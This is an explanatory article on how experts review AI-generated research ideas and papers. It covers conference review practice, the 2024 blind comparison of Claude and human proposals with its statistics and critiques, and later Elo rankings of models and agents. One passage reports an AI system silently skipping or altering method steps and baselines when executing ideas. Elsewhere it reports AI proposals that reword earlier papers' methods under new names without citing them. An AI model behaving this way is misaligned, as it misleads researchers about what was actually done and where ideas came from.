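# Human expert review of AI-generated research ideas and papers

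## How researchers judge research, and what changes when an AI wrote it

In peer review, researchers in a field judge a piece of work before a journal or conference publishes it. Since 2024, researchers have applied the same practice to work produced by large language models (LLMs), AI systems that generate text and code in response to instructions. Experts have rated research ideas proposed by models, graded the results after people carried out those ideas, and reviewed whole papers written by AI systems. Most of the evidence comes from machine learning, where many experiments need only a computer and the people who build these systems know the reviewers.

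### Peer review at a machine learning conference

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences. Two of the largest, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), follow roughly the same sequence.

NeurIPS (2026) requires main-track submissions to be a single anonymous file with up to nine pages of main text, followed by references, any appendices and a checklist on matters such as reproducibility. The organisers can reject a paper at this point without judging its merits, which is called desk rejection. The usual reasons are that the paper exceeds the page limit, reveals who wrote it or presents work already under review elsewhere. Invented references have recently become another reason. ICLR (2026) used software to compare the references in submissions with bibliographic databases.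 Area chairs and then program chairs checked whatever it flagged, and they desk rejected every paper in which they confirmed a fake reference.

The remaining papers go to reviewers, who are other researchers in the field. Reviewers say which papers they would like to read, and software and organisers match them to papers. A paper typically gets three or four reviewers (ICLR's 2026 total averages about four reviews per submission). Reviewers have three or four weeks. ICLR's had from 10 October to 1 November 2025, and NeurIPS's had from 29 May to 25 June 2026. ICLR asks each reviewer what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and well placed in the literature, whether the evidence supports the claims, and whether the work adds knowledge that the community will value. The reviewer then writes up strengths, weaknesses and questions, and gives scores. At NeurIPS in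 2026, the overall score runs from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), with 3 and 4 as borderline scores. Other venues and studies use other scales, so a score of 6 is hard to interpret without knowing the scale.

Authors can reply to the reviews, and reviewers can change their scores in response. An area chair, usually a more experienced researcher who oversees a batch of papers, then weighs the whole exchange, writes a summary judgement (the meta-review) and recommends acceptance or rejection. Senior area chairs check that the recommendations are consistent with one another.

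In this last step, area chairs do more than average the scores, so good scores make acceptance likely but not certain. NeurIPS tells its area chairs to pay more attention to the comments than to the scores, and an area chair who wants to overrule unanimous reviewers must justify the decision as thoroughly as a full review would. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes accepted papers that area chairs had fought for against the reviewers. It also describes highly rated papers that were rejected after area chairs produced evidence of problems the reviewers had missed.

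Acceptance rates need similar care. ICLR accepted 27.4% of its 2026 submissions, but authors withdrew about a quarter of them before a decision, and the rate among papers that reached a decision was about 39%.

A workshop is a smaller meeting attached to a conference, with its own organisers and reviewers and a lower bar for acceptance. NeurIPS notes in its reviewing guidelines that main-conference papers need strong support for their claims, while workshop papers may present ideas that are only partly supported or still in progress. NeurIPS also lets authors submit work to the main conference after presenting it at a workshop that does not formally publish its papers, and many do. An AI-written paper accepted at a workshop has passed a real test, but a less demanding one than most people picture when they hear that a paper "passed peer review".

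### An idea, an executed project and a finished paper

Experts can judge AI-generated research at three points, and what they have in front of them differs a great deal.

A research idea, or proposal, is a written plan for a study that nobody has run yet. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) gave human researchers and a language model the same template, with sections for a title, the problem, the motivation, the proposed method, a step-by-step experiment plan, worked examples and a fallback plan in case the method failed. The proposals averaged roughly 900 words for people and 1,200 for the model. A reviewer can look up whether the idea in a proposal is new and can spot a plan that makes no sense, but can only guess whether the method would work.

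In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each turned a proposal from the 2024 study into an executed project by running the experiments and writing a short paper of at least four pages. Reviewers saw both the paper and the code. The comments on one of the model's ideas, a way of instructing language models called Adaptive Confidence-Guided Prompting, show how reviewing a proposal differs from reviewing an executed project. Before anyone had run the experiments, a reviewer thought the idea exciting enough to publish *if* they showed significant improvements. Once the results were in, a reviewer wanted to know why the method had produced them. People did the experiments and the writing whether the idea came from a person or from the model, so the scores mainly reflect the idea, along with the skill and luck of the person who executed it.

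Conferences normally review finished papers, and reviewers rely mostly on the text. NeurIPS reviewers may read the appendices and the code, but they don't have to. A reviewer who reads only the main text trusts that the authors ran the experiments they describe. This matters more for an AI-written paper, where an AI system produced the text and usually ran the experiments. During its 2026 review round, ICLR warned that extensive or careless use of language models often leads to false claims, misrepresentations and made-up content. The amount of human contribution also varies between AI-written papers. Someone may have chosen the topic, discarded weaker drafts or fixed the figures, in which case the review partly judges that person's work.

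NeurIPS does not allow AI systems as authors, so an AI-written paper must name a human author, who is responsible for all of it, including the references.

### The criteria

Si and colleagues based their review forms on those used by conferences. Reviewers scored each criterion from 1 to 10 and briefly explained each score.

- Novelty: whether the idea differs from existing work and brings fresh insight. A 5 means there are differences, but too few for a new paper; a 6 means there are probably enough.
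- Excitement: how much the work would matter to the field. A 6 is enough for a major conference, and a 10 is worth a best-paper award.
- Feasibility: whether a typical doctoral student could carry the idea out in one to two months, with plenty of access to commercial models but little computing hardware. Reviewers scored this only for ideas.
- Effectiveness: whether the method works better than the baselines, which are the established methods one compares it with.
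- Soundness: whether the method is technically correct and the experiments well designed, with suitable data, measures and baselines. Reviewers scored this only for executed projects.
- Overall score: a separate judgement, tied to what a major conference would do. A 5 is just below the threshold for acceptance and a 6 just above it.

The effectiveness score means different things in the two studies. Reviewers scored the *expected* effectiveness of ideas, but the actual results of executed projects. Although both scores run from 1 to 10, subtracting one from the other compares a prediction with an outcome.

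In the 2024 ratings, the overall score correlated strongly with excitement (0.854, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none) and novelty (0.725). It had almost no correlation with feasibility (0.097), so an idea could be very hard to carry out and still get a high overall score.

Conferences use similar criteria under different names. NeurIPS reviewers rate quality, clarity, significance and originality. Originality is close to novelty, significance to excitement, and quality to soundness, but clarity has no counterpart in the studies by Si and colleagues. Conferences have no standard criterion for effectiveness. ICLR, for example, tells reviewers that failing to beat the best existing results is not, by itself, a reason to reject a paper.

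### Blinding, random assignment and chance

In blind review, the judge does not know who or what produced the work. Conferences hide authors and reviewers from each other, mostly to keep reputations and grudges from affecting the verdict. A comparison of human and AI work needs to hide which is which, because a reviewer who knew might score the AI work lower or higher for that reason alone. Removing names isn't enough, because style can reveal the source. So Si and colleagues had a language model rewrite every proposal in the same style, and the first author checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

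In the execution study, participants named the topics they preferred, and the organisers then randomly assigned each of them an idea from those topics. If participants had chosen their own ideas, they might have taken the ones that looked most promising. And if the strongest programmers had preferred the human ideas, their skill would have made those ideas look better. Random assignment can still produce uneven groups, but only by chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large the differences are likely to be.

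Suppose the AI ideas in a study score higher on average than the human ones. Some gap would turn up by luck even if the two sources were equally good. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. A low p-value does not mean the gap is large or important.

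In the 2024 study, whether AI ideas scored significantly higher than human ideas on excitement depended on whether the analysis counted reviews or ideas. The AI ideas averaged 5.19 and the human ideas 4.55. When Si and colleagues treated each of the 228 reviews as a separate piece of evidence, p was 0.04. But each idea had two to four reviewers, and several reviews of one idea are still evidence about only one idea. When they averaged the reviews first, so that each of the 98 ideas counted once, the gap barely changed, but p rose to 0.08. Counting ideas is the safer choice if the claim is about AI ideas in general.

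Testing several criteria makes it more likely that at least one will show a significant difference by chance. With five independent tests and no real differences, the probability that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is about 23%. The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, so a p-value of 0.02 on one of five criteria becomes 0.10 and is no longer significant. The 0.04 and 0.08 above already include this correction. In the execution study, Si and colleagues instead controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. This standard is more lenient and misses fewer real differences.

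With either correction, a p-value above 0.05 does not show that two groups are equal. In a study of only a few dozen works, a real difference of half a point on a ten-point scale can easily go undetected.

### Time and trust

Making these judgments more trustworthy takes more expert time. Reviewers in the 2024 study spent about half an hour on each idea, but they had no results to look at. Producing results took an average of 103 hours of work per project before reviewers could start assessing them.

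Experts who read the same work often disagree, so spending more hours on a review doesn't guarantee a sound verdict. It also isn't always clear that an expert did the judging. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) cites a survey in which more than half of researchers reported using AI tools while reviewing. ICLR ran two detectors on all its 2026 reviews and alerted area chairs to those that both detectors flagged as entirely AI-written. Si and colleagues had their reviewers promise not to use AI tools, and a study can do little more than that when reviewers work from home.

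Both questions become more pressing when a machine can produce ideas and papers faster than people can read them. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that a polished manuscript used to indicate months of work, so reviewers could treat good prose as a rough proxy for good research. Now, he argues, a single author can generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. Kostakos calls the piece a provocation and offers no data for it, but conference organisers describe the same pressure. The chairs of the position paper track at NeurIPS (2026), which takes argumentative essays, required authors to write the text substantially themselves, because AI-generated text leaves reviewers with the work of checking it. They then desk rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, largely based on results from a commercial AI detector. At its default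 setting, the detector flagged 28.2% of submissions as AI-generated throughout, up from 8.2% the year before. When the chairs had it examine shorter stretches of text, this year's figure dropped to about 2%, so the true level is very uncertain. The rise is better supported, because the chairs measured both years in the same way.

A shortage of reviewing time also lowers the quality of reviews. Verma points out that most reviewers are unpaid and many are early in their careers. The NeurIPS chairs wrote in 2025 that growth had forced them to recruit more widely, which meant more first-time area chairs and a greater chance that inexperienced people would handle a paper. They said this makes decisions noisier.

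Noise in ratings does more damage when reviewers are choosing from a larger pool of ideas. The model in the 2024 study produced 4,000 short ideas on each topic, most of them near-duplicates, and the few worth an expert's attention had to be picked out. If ratings depend partly on luck, many of the top-rated ideas in a large pool will have got there mainly by luck, and the larger the pool, the more luck an idea needs to reach the top.

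## The 2024 blind comparison of AI and human research ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, expert reviewers rated a language model's proposals as more novel than those of human researchers, by 5.64 to 4.84 on a ten-point scale. Si and colleagues present this as the first statistically significant result on whether models can match experts at coming up with research ideas, and much of the later work on AI ideas responds to it. The study is carefully designed, but its result is narrower than it sounds, mostly for reasons that appear in its own tables.

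### Who wrote and who reviewed

Si and colleagues recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Of these, 49 wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas. 24 people did both, and none reviewed their own idea. The team recruited through Slack channels, X and the NAACL 2024 conference, and required participants to have at least one paper at a major AI venue.

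Most of these experts were students. The 49 writers included 36 doctoral students, nine master's students and one postdoc, and the median writer had ten papers and 125 citations. The reviewers were a little more senior, and 72 of the 79 had already reviewed for a major AI conference or journal. Chenglei Si, the first author, said in *Can AIs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast recorded in October 2024, that the intended baseline was the average PhD student.

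The human writers had ten days and received $300 each, with another $1,000 for each of the five whose ideas scored highest. They reported spending 5.5 hours on average and promised not to use AI tools. They submitted fifty ideas, and the organisers removed one because it essentially paraphrased an existing paper's abstract.

Reviewers named their two preferred topics and said how many ideas they would read, from two to seven. The organisers then assigned ideas at random within those topics. Every reviewer got at least one human idea and one AI idea, and nobody reviewed an idea from their own institution.

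### Matching the topics and hiding the style

All the ideas concern prompting, or finding better ways to instruct a language model without retraining it. Si and colleagues chose this area because prompting projects need little hardware and can still have a large impact. The standard example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in steps. The researchers also wanted ideas that others could later carry out in a reasonable time.

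The study covered seven topics within prompting: social bias, coding, safety, multilingual tasks, factual accuracy, mathematics and uncertainty. Each writer picked one, and the organisers matched every human idea with an AI idea on the same topic. Factual accuracy was the most popular, with 11 ideas from each source, while social bias and mathematics had four from each. Without this matching, a model that mostly produced ideas on safe, dull topics could have lost because of its choice of topics alone.

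The human writers and the model got the same instructions, template and sample proposal. The sample described Chain-of-Verification, a published method in which a model checks its answer by generating and answering follow-up questions.

The prompt for the style normalisation, which gave all the proposals a common style, allowed changes to wording, punctuation and layout but forbade adding or dropping any detail. The one exception was updating old versions of Claude and LLaMA (two families of language models) to the current ones. An outdated model name could otherwise have hinted at a proposal's source.

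In the 2024 study's own small test, experts who saw ideas after one rewrite identified their source correctly only 50% of the time. Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025) tested how well software could do this in *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*. They took 846 conference papers published between 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, extracted the problem each paper addressed and had language models propose their own solutions. Models then summarised both the papers' ideas and the models' ideas and reworded them repeatedly. After the initial summary, the best classifier reached an F1 score of 92.3, where guessing gives about 50. After five stages the same classifier scored 63.2, and several others scored in the fifties. A single rewrite therefore leaves plenty of clues for a trained classifier. Human reviewers have had no such training, but some of the clues aren't subtle, such as the words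 "adaptive", "hybrid" and "dynamically", which pointed to a model.

In the 2024 study, the most conspicuous clues to authorship may have survived because the prompt also forbade renaming methods. The model gave its methods names like "Linguistic Pivot Constellation" and "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", while one of the human proposals was called "Modular Calibration for Long-form Answers". A reviewer familiar with chatbot output might well have suspected which proposals were AI-generated. The 50% result counts against this, but the test was too small to rule out that reviewers guessed somewhat better than chance. It is also unclear whether such suspicion would have raised or lowered a reviewer's scores.

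### How the generator worked

Si and colleagues built their idea generator around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. They kept the generator simple because they wanted to measure what current models could do, not to invent a better system.

The generator first used Claude to search Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers. Claude could search by keyword, look up individual papers or follow a paper's references, and it chose each search based on the results of earlier ones. It stopped at 120 papers per topic, then scored them for relevance, for whether they reported experiments, and for how likely they were to inspire new projects.

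Next, Claude wrote 4,000 short "seed" ideas on each topic. The prompt included six examples summarised from good published papers and, half the time, the titles and abstracts of ten of the papers Claude had found. The researchers expected most ideas to be poor and a few excellent, so generating more ideas would help, provided a later step could pick out the excellent ones. To keep the ideas varied, the prompt also included the titles of all earlier ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them.

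Claude still repeated earlier ideas. Si and colleagues found the repeats with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They compared every idea with all the earlier ones on its topic and discarded it if its similarity to any of them exceeded 0.8, where 1 means identical. About 200 of the 4,000 ideas (5%) remained. Each batch added fewer new ideas than the one before, until the total hardly grew. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, reran the generator with only 500 seed ideas and still got 138 distinct ones. Generating eight times as many ideas therefore produced less than 50% more distinct ones.

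Even the count of 200 distinct ideas may be too high. Two of the examples that Si and colleagues published are "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting". Both prompt a model to consider several answers at once and derive its uncertainty from them. Their similarity is 0.77, so they count as two ideas. "Fractal Uncertainty Decomposition" and "Semantic Fractal Decomposition" have a similarity of 0.81 and count as one. The two pairs don't seem different in kind. Any cut-off will produce cases like this, and Si and colleagues chose theirs by looking at examples, but the exact number of "distinct" ideas shouldn't be given much weight.

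Claude expanded the surviving seeds into full proposals. It then compared each proposal with the ten most relevant papers it could find and checked whether an ordinary academic lab could do the work. These checks together removed only about 1% of proposals.

Si and colleagues ranked the ideas by having Claude compare them in pairs, because it was bad at predicting a paper's review score directly but better at comparing two papers. When shown one accepted and one rejected ICLR submission, both rewritten as proposals, it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. The ranking used a Swiss-system tournament, a format common in chess. In each round, Claude compares proposals that have similar points, and the better one in each pair gets a point. No proposal is eliminated. If 200 proposals enter, about six have the maximum of five points after five rounds. The study needed four to 11 proposals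 per topic.

Across all seven topics, 28,000 seeds yielded roughly 1,400 distinct ideas, and the top 49 went to reviewers. Each human writer submitted one idea. This is a fair way to test the system, because a machine can easily generate far too many ideas and discard most of them. However, the AI scores apply only to the model's preselected best ideas, and the study doesn't measure the quality of a typical idea from Claude.

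### The ideas picked by hand

Because the automatic ranking was far from perfect, the study included another set of 49 AI ideas, which Si picked himself from the generated proposals, again matched by topic. This was meant to estimate how good the AI ideas could look with a better selector. The scores for this set therefore reflect both the model's ideas and one researcher's judgement of them.

Si was not a neutral selector. The authors disclosed that, before the experiment, he expected the AI to win, while Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto expected no difference. Si also checked that the human proposals had kept their content during the rewriting. Neither role gives a strong reason to doubt the results, because the reviewers were blind and the model-ranked ideas don't depend on his picks. But his part in the selection is a reason to treat the model-ranked ideas as the main comparison.

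According to the paper, 17 of Si's 49 picks were also among the 49 that Claude had ranked highest. (The paper's breakdown by topic adds up to 18, but Gupta and Pruthi count 81 distinct AI proposals, which fits 17.) The results table counts the reviews of these shared ideas twice, once in each AI group. It therefore lists 337 reviews (119 for human ideas, 109 for model-ranked AI ideas and 109 for hand-picked ones), 39 more than the 298 the organisers collected.

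More than a third of the reviews used to calculate one AI group's average score were also used for the other's. Both groups scored higher than the human ideas, but this overlap makes that weaker evidence than the same result from two separate samples.

### The scores

The table gives each group's average score, with the standard deviation in brackets. The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. In a typical bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of the scores lie within one standard deviation of the average.

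| Criterion (1 to 10) | Human ideas | AI ideas ranked by Claude | AI ideas picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 (1.79) | 5.64 (1.76) | 5.81 (1.66) |
| Excitement | 4.55 (1.89) | 5.19 (1.73) | 5.46 (1.82) |
| Feasibility | 6.61 (1.99) | 6.34 (1.88) | 6.44 (1.63) |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 (1.76) | 5.47 (1.58) | 5.55 (1.52) |
| Overall | 4.68 (1.90) | 4.85 (1.70) | 5.34 (1.79) |

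The novelty gap of 0.8 points is less than half a standard deviation, so the scores of AI and human ideas overlapped considerably. If one averages the reviews of each idea and assumes roughly bell-shaped scores, a randomly chosen AI idea would score higher on novelty than a randomly chosen human idea about two times in three.

The median novelty score was 5 for human ideas, just short of enough for a new paper, and 6 for AI ideas, which is probably enough. But all three groups of ideas averaged below 6 on the overall score, so reviewers would have rejected the average idea from any source.

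For a system designed to produce many ideas and keep a few, the best ideas may matter more than the average. The AI ideas also did somewhat better at the top, where the best AI idea averaged 7.5 overall and the best human idea averaged 6.67. This is weak evidence, because each idea had only two to four reviews and a good part of any top score is luck. The host of The Cognitive Revolution said that nine of Si's ten favourite ideas turned out to be AI-generated, but this is even weaker evidence. If Si was choosing from all the distinct proposals in the study, 81 of the 130 came from the AI, so about six of the ten would be AI ideas by chance.

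### Three ways of counting the same reviews

Si and colleagues ran their comparison three times, because each way of counting leaves a different source of error in place.

The first test treated each review as a separate data point, which overstates the evidence because several reviews can be of the same idea. The second averaged each idea's reviews, leaving 49 data points per group.

The third test accounted for some reviewers scoring more generously than others. If generous reviewers happened to get more of the AI ideas, those ideas would look better than they were. For each of the 70 reviewers who could be used in the comparison, the authors subtracted the reviewer's average score for human ideas from their average for model-ranked AI ideas, which cancels out any generosity applied to both. This method has its own flaw, because it treats two reviewers of the same idea as independent.

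Both sets of AI ideas scored significantly higher on novelty than the human ideas in all three tests. With reviews as the unit of analysis, p was below 0.01. With ideas as the unit, p was 0.03 for the model-ranked ideas and below 0.01 for the hand-picked ones. With reviewers as the unit, the model-ranked ideas scored 0.94 points higher than the human ideas, and p was below 0.01.

The result for excitement is less secure. The hand-picked ideas scored significantly higher than the human ones in all three tests, but the model-ranked ideas did so only when the unit of analysis was the review or the reviewer, not when it was the idea (p = 0.08). The evidence for a difference in overall score is weaker still. The hand-picked ideas scored significantly higher in two tests and fell just short of significance in the third (p = 0.06), while the model-ranked ideas did not score significantly higher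 in any.

No test found a significant difference in feasibility. Si and colleagues nevertheless describe the AI ideas in the abstract as "judged slightly weaker on feasibility", and they kept the phrase in the version that appeared at ICLR in 2025. The AI ideas did score lower on average, but the gap of about a quarter of a point could easily be due to chance in a study of this size. Si and colleagues are more careful in the body of the paper, where they say the study was too small to settle the matter.

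An appendix combines the approaches in a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of an idea's source while allowing for differences between reviewers, ideas and topics. The estimated novelty advantage is 0.76 points for the model-ranked ideas (p = 0.023) and 0.90 for the hand-picked ones (p = 0.003). Differences between reviewers account for about twice as much of the variation in novelty scores as differences between ideas do, which shows why the authors worried about reviewers. This fits with how little the reviewers agreed about which ideas were good (56.1%, where chance is 50%).

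These analyses rule out a couple of specific mistakes, but they can't replace a second study because they all use the same reviews. With ideas as the unit of analysis, the novelty advantage could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 points.

### Were the human ideas any good?

The most obvious objection is that the human writers weren't trying very hard. In a survey after the study, 37 of the 49 said they had come up with their idea on the spot, and the other 12 said they already had it. On average, they ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas. Si and colleagues conclude that the ideas they collected were probably median ones for these researchers.

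This is a fair objection, but the 43% is less damaging than it looks because the survey asked about past ideas that people had actually worked on. Researchers drop most of their ideas long before that stage, so a median idea from this set has already passed some selection. On the other hand, people were grading their own work, and the blind reviewers put the average human idea below the acceptance threshold.

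Researchers also had an incentive to keep their best ideas for themselves. An excellent idea can become a paper, which is worth far more to a doctoral student than $300 and a chance at a bonus, and the strangers who received the idea might arrange for somebody else to carry it out. So the study compares the best of 1,400 machine ideas with what a doctoral student is willing to produce and give away in an afternoon. Some such comparison is unavoidable if human ideas are to be written to order, on set topics and in a set format, but it doesn't show how the model compares with researchers' best work.

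Si and colleagues accept the point and proposed another comparison in response. In July 2024 they had their system generate ideas on 23 topics from the call for papers of EMNLP, a large NLP conference. They stored the ideas and registered a plan to compare them with the papers that the conference would accept that autumn. Accepted papers are a much harder standard, and because the ideas were stored before the list of papers came out, the list could not have influenced them.

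They gave similar answers to other objections. They chose prompting because the projects take few resources to carry out, and said that conclusions could differ in other fields. They called the study preliminary when addressing whether ratings of ideas alone mean much, and announced the follow-up in which Si and colleagues had researchers carry the ideas out. They also tried having an AI system carry out the ideas, but decided not to use the results as evidence. The code ran, but the system often skipped or altered steps in the method or the baselines, so the results could be misleading.

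### Length, detail and what reviewers rewarded

The AI proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902. Style normalisation couldn't remove this difference because it was designed to leave the content unchanged. Longer proposals can look better thought out, and even the mixed-effects model does not adjust for length.

One published pair of ideas, both on uncertainty, shows what the extra length can add. The human-written "Modular Calibration for Long-form Answers" has several worked examples that consist largely of placeholders for questions or answers. The AI's "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification" works through a full example about a train, adds experiments that remove one part of the method at a time, and plans a test on unfamiliar data. One reviewer cited these extra analyses as a reason the idea might be enough for a conference. A model can produce such material easily,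 but a person five hours into a $300 task is likely to leave it out first.

Greater length would not obviously raise novelty scores in particular. If length mainly made proposals look thorough, the largest gains would probably be in feasibility or expected effectiveness, where the sources hardly differed. Length seems more likely to have raised the overall score than to explain the difference in novelty.

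The overall score correlated with excitement and novelty but hardly with feasibility, so it should have favoured bold ideas that may not work. The model-ranked AI ideas scored 0.64 points higher than the human ideas on excitement. Given the correlation between excitement and the overall score, they should also have scored about half a point higher overall, but the actual gap was 0.17. Reviewers apparently marked the AI ideas down for some other reason.

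Si and colleagues had Claude group the points made in the reviews, then checked the groups by hand. Reviewers said the AI ideas often left out how a central step would work; one reviewer of the "constellation" idea asked how to compute the weighted sum it called for. The AI ideas also used datasets that didn't suit the question or omitted the obvious method to compare against. Some relied on assumptions that reviewers found implausible, such as that a model can reliably flag its own false statements. One required retraining BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, though participants had been told to assume little computing hardware. Reviewers criticized the human ideas for sticking to familiar problems and datasets and often changing an existing method only a little, but they tended to believe the ideas would work.

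Given that pattern, some of the novelty gap may come from the humans being realistic, since it is easier to propose an untried idea without considering why nobody has tried it.

### New, or only new to the reviewer?

The sharpest outside criticism concerns what a novelty score means. Reviewers could search the literature, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers as grounds for doubting that a method was new. But reviewers were filling in a general form with five scores, and finding a close predecessor was only part of their job.

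Gupta and Pruthi instead gave 13 experts 50 AI-generated research documents and asked them to look for existing work that the documents resembled. The experts judged 24% of the documents to be copied from earlier papers or to borrow heavily from them. In the version published at the ACL conference, Gupta and Pruthi add that a further 32% partly overlapped with earlier work. These documents describe a known method in new words and under a new name, without copying sentences or citing the source.

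Two of the four AI examples that Si and colleagues published were among the copied ones. One was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification". Its three original reviewers each gave it a 6 for novelty, and one wrote that they had looked for prior work with exactly the same idea and found none. An expert who was specifically looking for a match found one in a 2023 paper. Claude's own novelty check had also missed the match.

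Ideas with very similar predecessors score 3 for novelty. If 24% of the AI ideas in the 2024 study had such predecessors and informed reviewers had scored them accordingly, the AI average would fall from 5.64 to about 5.0, and most of the gap between AI and human ideas would disappear. This rough calculation is unfair to the AI because it leaves the human scores unchanged. An equally determined search would surely have found predecessors for some of the human proposals too; the organisers had already found one paraphrased abstract, apparently without looking very hard. A proper comparison needs the same search on both sides. Until then, the safe conclusion is that AI ideas seemed more novel to reviewers who had about half an hour for each.

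### A result about a model from 2024

The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is long out of date, so the scores in the table don't show how good AI ideas are now. The repetition may be a more lasting problem, though the best recent evidence is about something slightly different.

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) looked at whether models keep proposing the same kinds of idea. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. They gave the titles and abstracts of those works to nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine, then sorted the human and AI ideas by type. Two of the authors had already checked its labels against their own judgement on a separate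 set of 150 papers.

Connecting separate lines of research motivated 12.1% of the human ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas. Combining or unifying existing methods was the main contribution of 5.1% of the human ideas and of 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas.

Part of this difference may be due to the set-up. The prompt told models to identify gaps across the papers they were given, which encourages ideas that connect those papers. The human ideas had been through months of experiments and peer review before anyone classified them. The difference is so large and consistent across models that the prompt probably doesn't account for all of it. But a narrow range doesn't make each idea worse. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how precisely an idea identifies the obstacle it is meant to overcome, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.60 and the published human work 2.56.

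## Later expert ratings of AI ideas, with newer models and other methods

The larger expert studies since 2024 used newer models than the original blind comparison, but they also changed what reviewers compared the AI ideas with and what questions reviewers answered about them. Both changes affect the results. Experts clearly prefer proposals from newer models to those from older ones, but none of these studies has confirmed that AI ideas seem more novel than human ones.

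### Choosing between two AI proposals

*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with one another and did not include human ideas. It tested 14 language models and five research agents, which are programs that use a language model and tools to carry out several steps of research. Each agent was tested with two models, GPT-4o from 2024 and DeepSeek V3.2 from late 2025, for a total of 24 systems.

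Every system started from the same material. The team took computer science papers published in the past five years, each with a new method and at least ten citations, and collected the titles and abstracts of the works those papers cited. Each system had to find a gap in that literature and propose a method to fill it, without searching for anything else.

A researcher who knew the topic then saw two proposals side by side, in random order and without the names of the systems. For each of five criteria, the researcher picked the better proposal or answered "tie" or "both bad".

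- Overall quality: which idea the researcher would rather spend time and resources on.
- Novelty: which method is more distinctive and has more substance behind the buzzwords.
- Feasibility: which plan is more realistic about hardware and available data.
- Significance: which problem matters more.
- Specificity: which proposal gives more concrete technical detail.

The 105 researchers, from doctoral students to faculty, made more than 6,000 such comparisons. Because they chose between two proposals instead of scoring each one, it did not matter whether a reviewer was generous or strict. But the better of two proposals may still be poor. The researchers also judged novelty without looking anything up, so they could miss a copied idea if they did not know the original.

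### How Elo turns wins into a ranking

With 24 systems there are 276 possible pairings, so each came up only about 23 times on average. Counting wins alone would favour systems that happened to face weak opponents. Elo ratings, which come from chess, correct for the strength of the opponent.

The difference between two ratings predicts a result. If a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, the expected score of system A against system B is

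$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. On overall quality, GPT-5.1 ended with a rating of 1294 and DeepSeek V3.2 with 1100. The gap of 194 points gives GPT-5.1 an expected score of about 0.75.

In chess, a player's rating changes after each game by $K \times (S - E)$, where $S$ is the actual score, $E$ is the expected score and $K$ sets how much a single game counts. With $K = 32$, a common choice, a win over DeepSeek V3.2 would raise GPT-5.1 by 32 × (1 − 0.75) = 8 points, to 1302, and lower DeepSeek V3.2 by 8. GPT-5.1 would lose 8 points for a tie and 24 for a loss, because an upset gives more information about the ratings than an expected result.

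Ideation Arena rated the systems with the Bradley–Terry model, which finds the ratings that make all the observed verdicts together most probable. Chess ratings use the same core formula, but they are updated over time because players get better and worse. The systems in Ideation Arena stayed the same throughout, so all the comparisons could be fitted together, and their order made no difference. "Both bad" verdicts counted as ties.

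### Which models and agents came out ahead

GPT-5.1 came first overall and first or second on every criterion. The agent AI-Researcher, running on DeepSeek V3.2, was 17 points behind, a gap too small to show which was better. Claude 4.5 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet followed at 1221, and Kimi K2 was the best open model without an agent, at 1134.

The agents are more interesting, because most of them didn't help. The table gives overall quality ratings for each design on both models.

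| System | On DeepSeek V3.2 | On GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Model without an agent | 1100 | 830 |
| AI-Researcher | 1277 | 972 |
| Virtual Scientists | 930 | 843 |
| ResearchAgent | 911 | 839 |
| SciMON | 872 | 728 |
| MOOSE-Chem | 821 | 675 |

AI-Researcher drafts several possible directions, picks one and writes it up in a fixed structure. It gained 177 points on one model and 142 on the other. ResearchAgent, which has other agents score and revise its drafts, used even more computation on DeepSeek V3.2 but did worse than the model alone.

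These results don't show that the other designs are bad in their normal form, because Chen and colleagues switched off the agents' searches and outside databases to give every system the same information. SciMON depends on retrieving related work to make its ideas differ from that work, and MOOSE-Chem was built for chemistry. AI-Researcher also lost its search tools and its ability to run experiments, but it apparently kept the part that mattered for writing proposals.

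Progress between model generations is easier to see. By the formula above, GPT-5.1 would have an expected score against GPT-4o of 0.94 on overall quality and 0.87 on novelty. These are large differences for models released about a year and a half apart. The newest models in the ranking are now about a year old.

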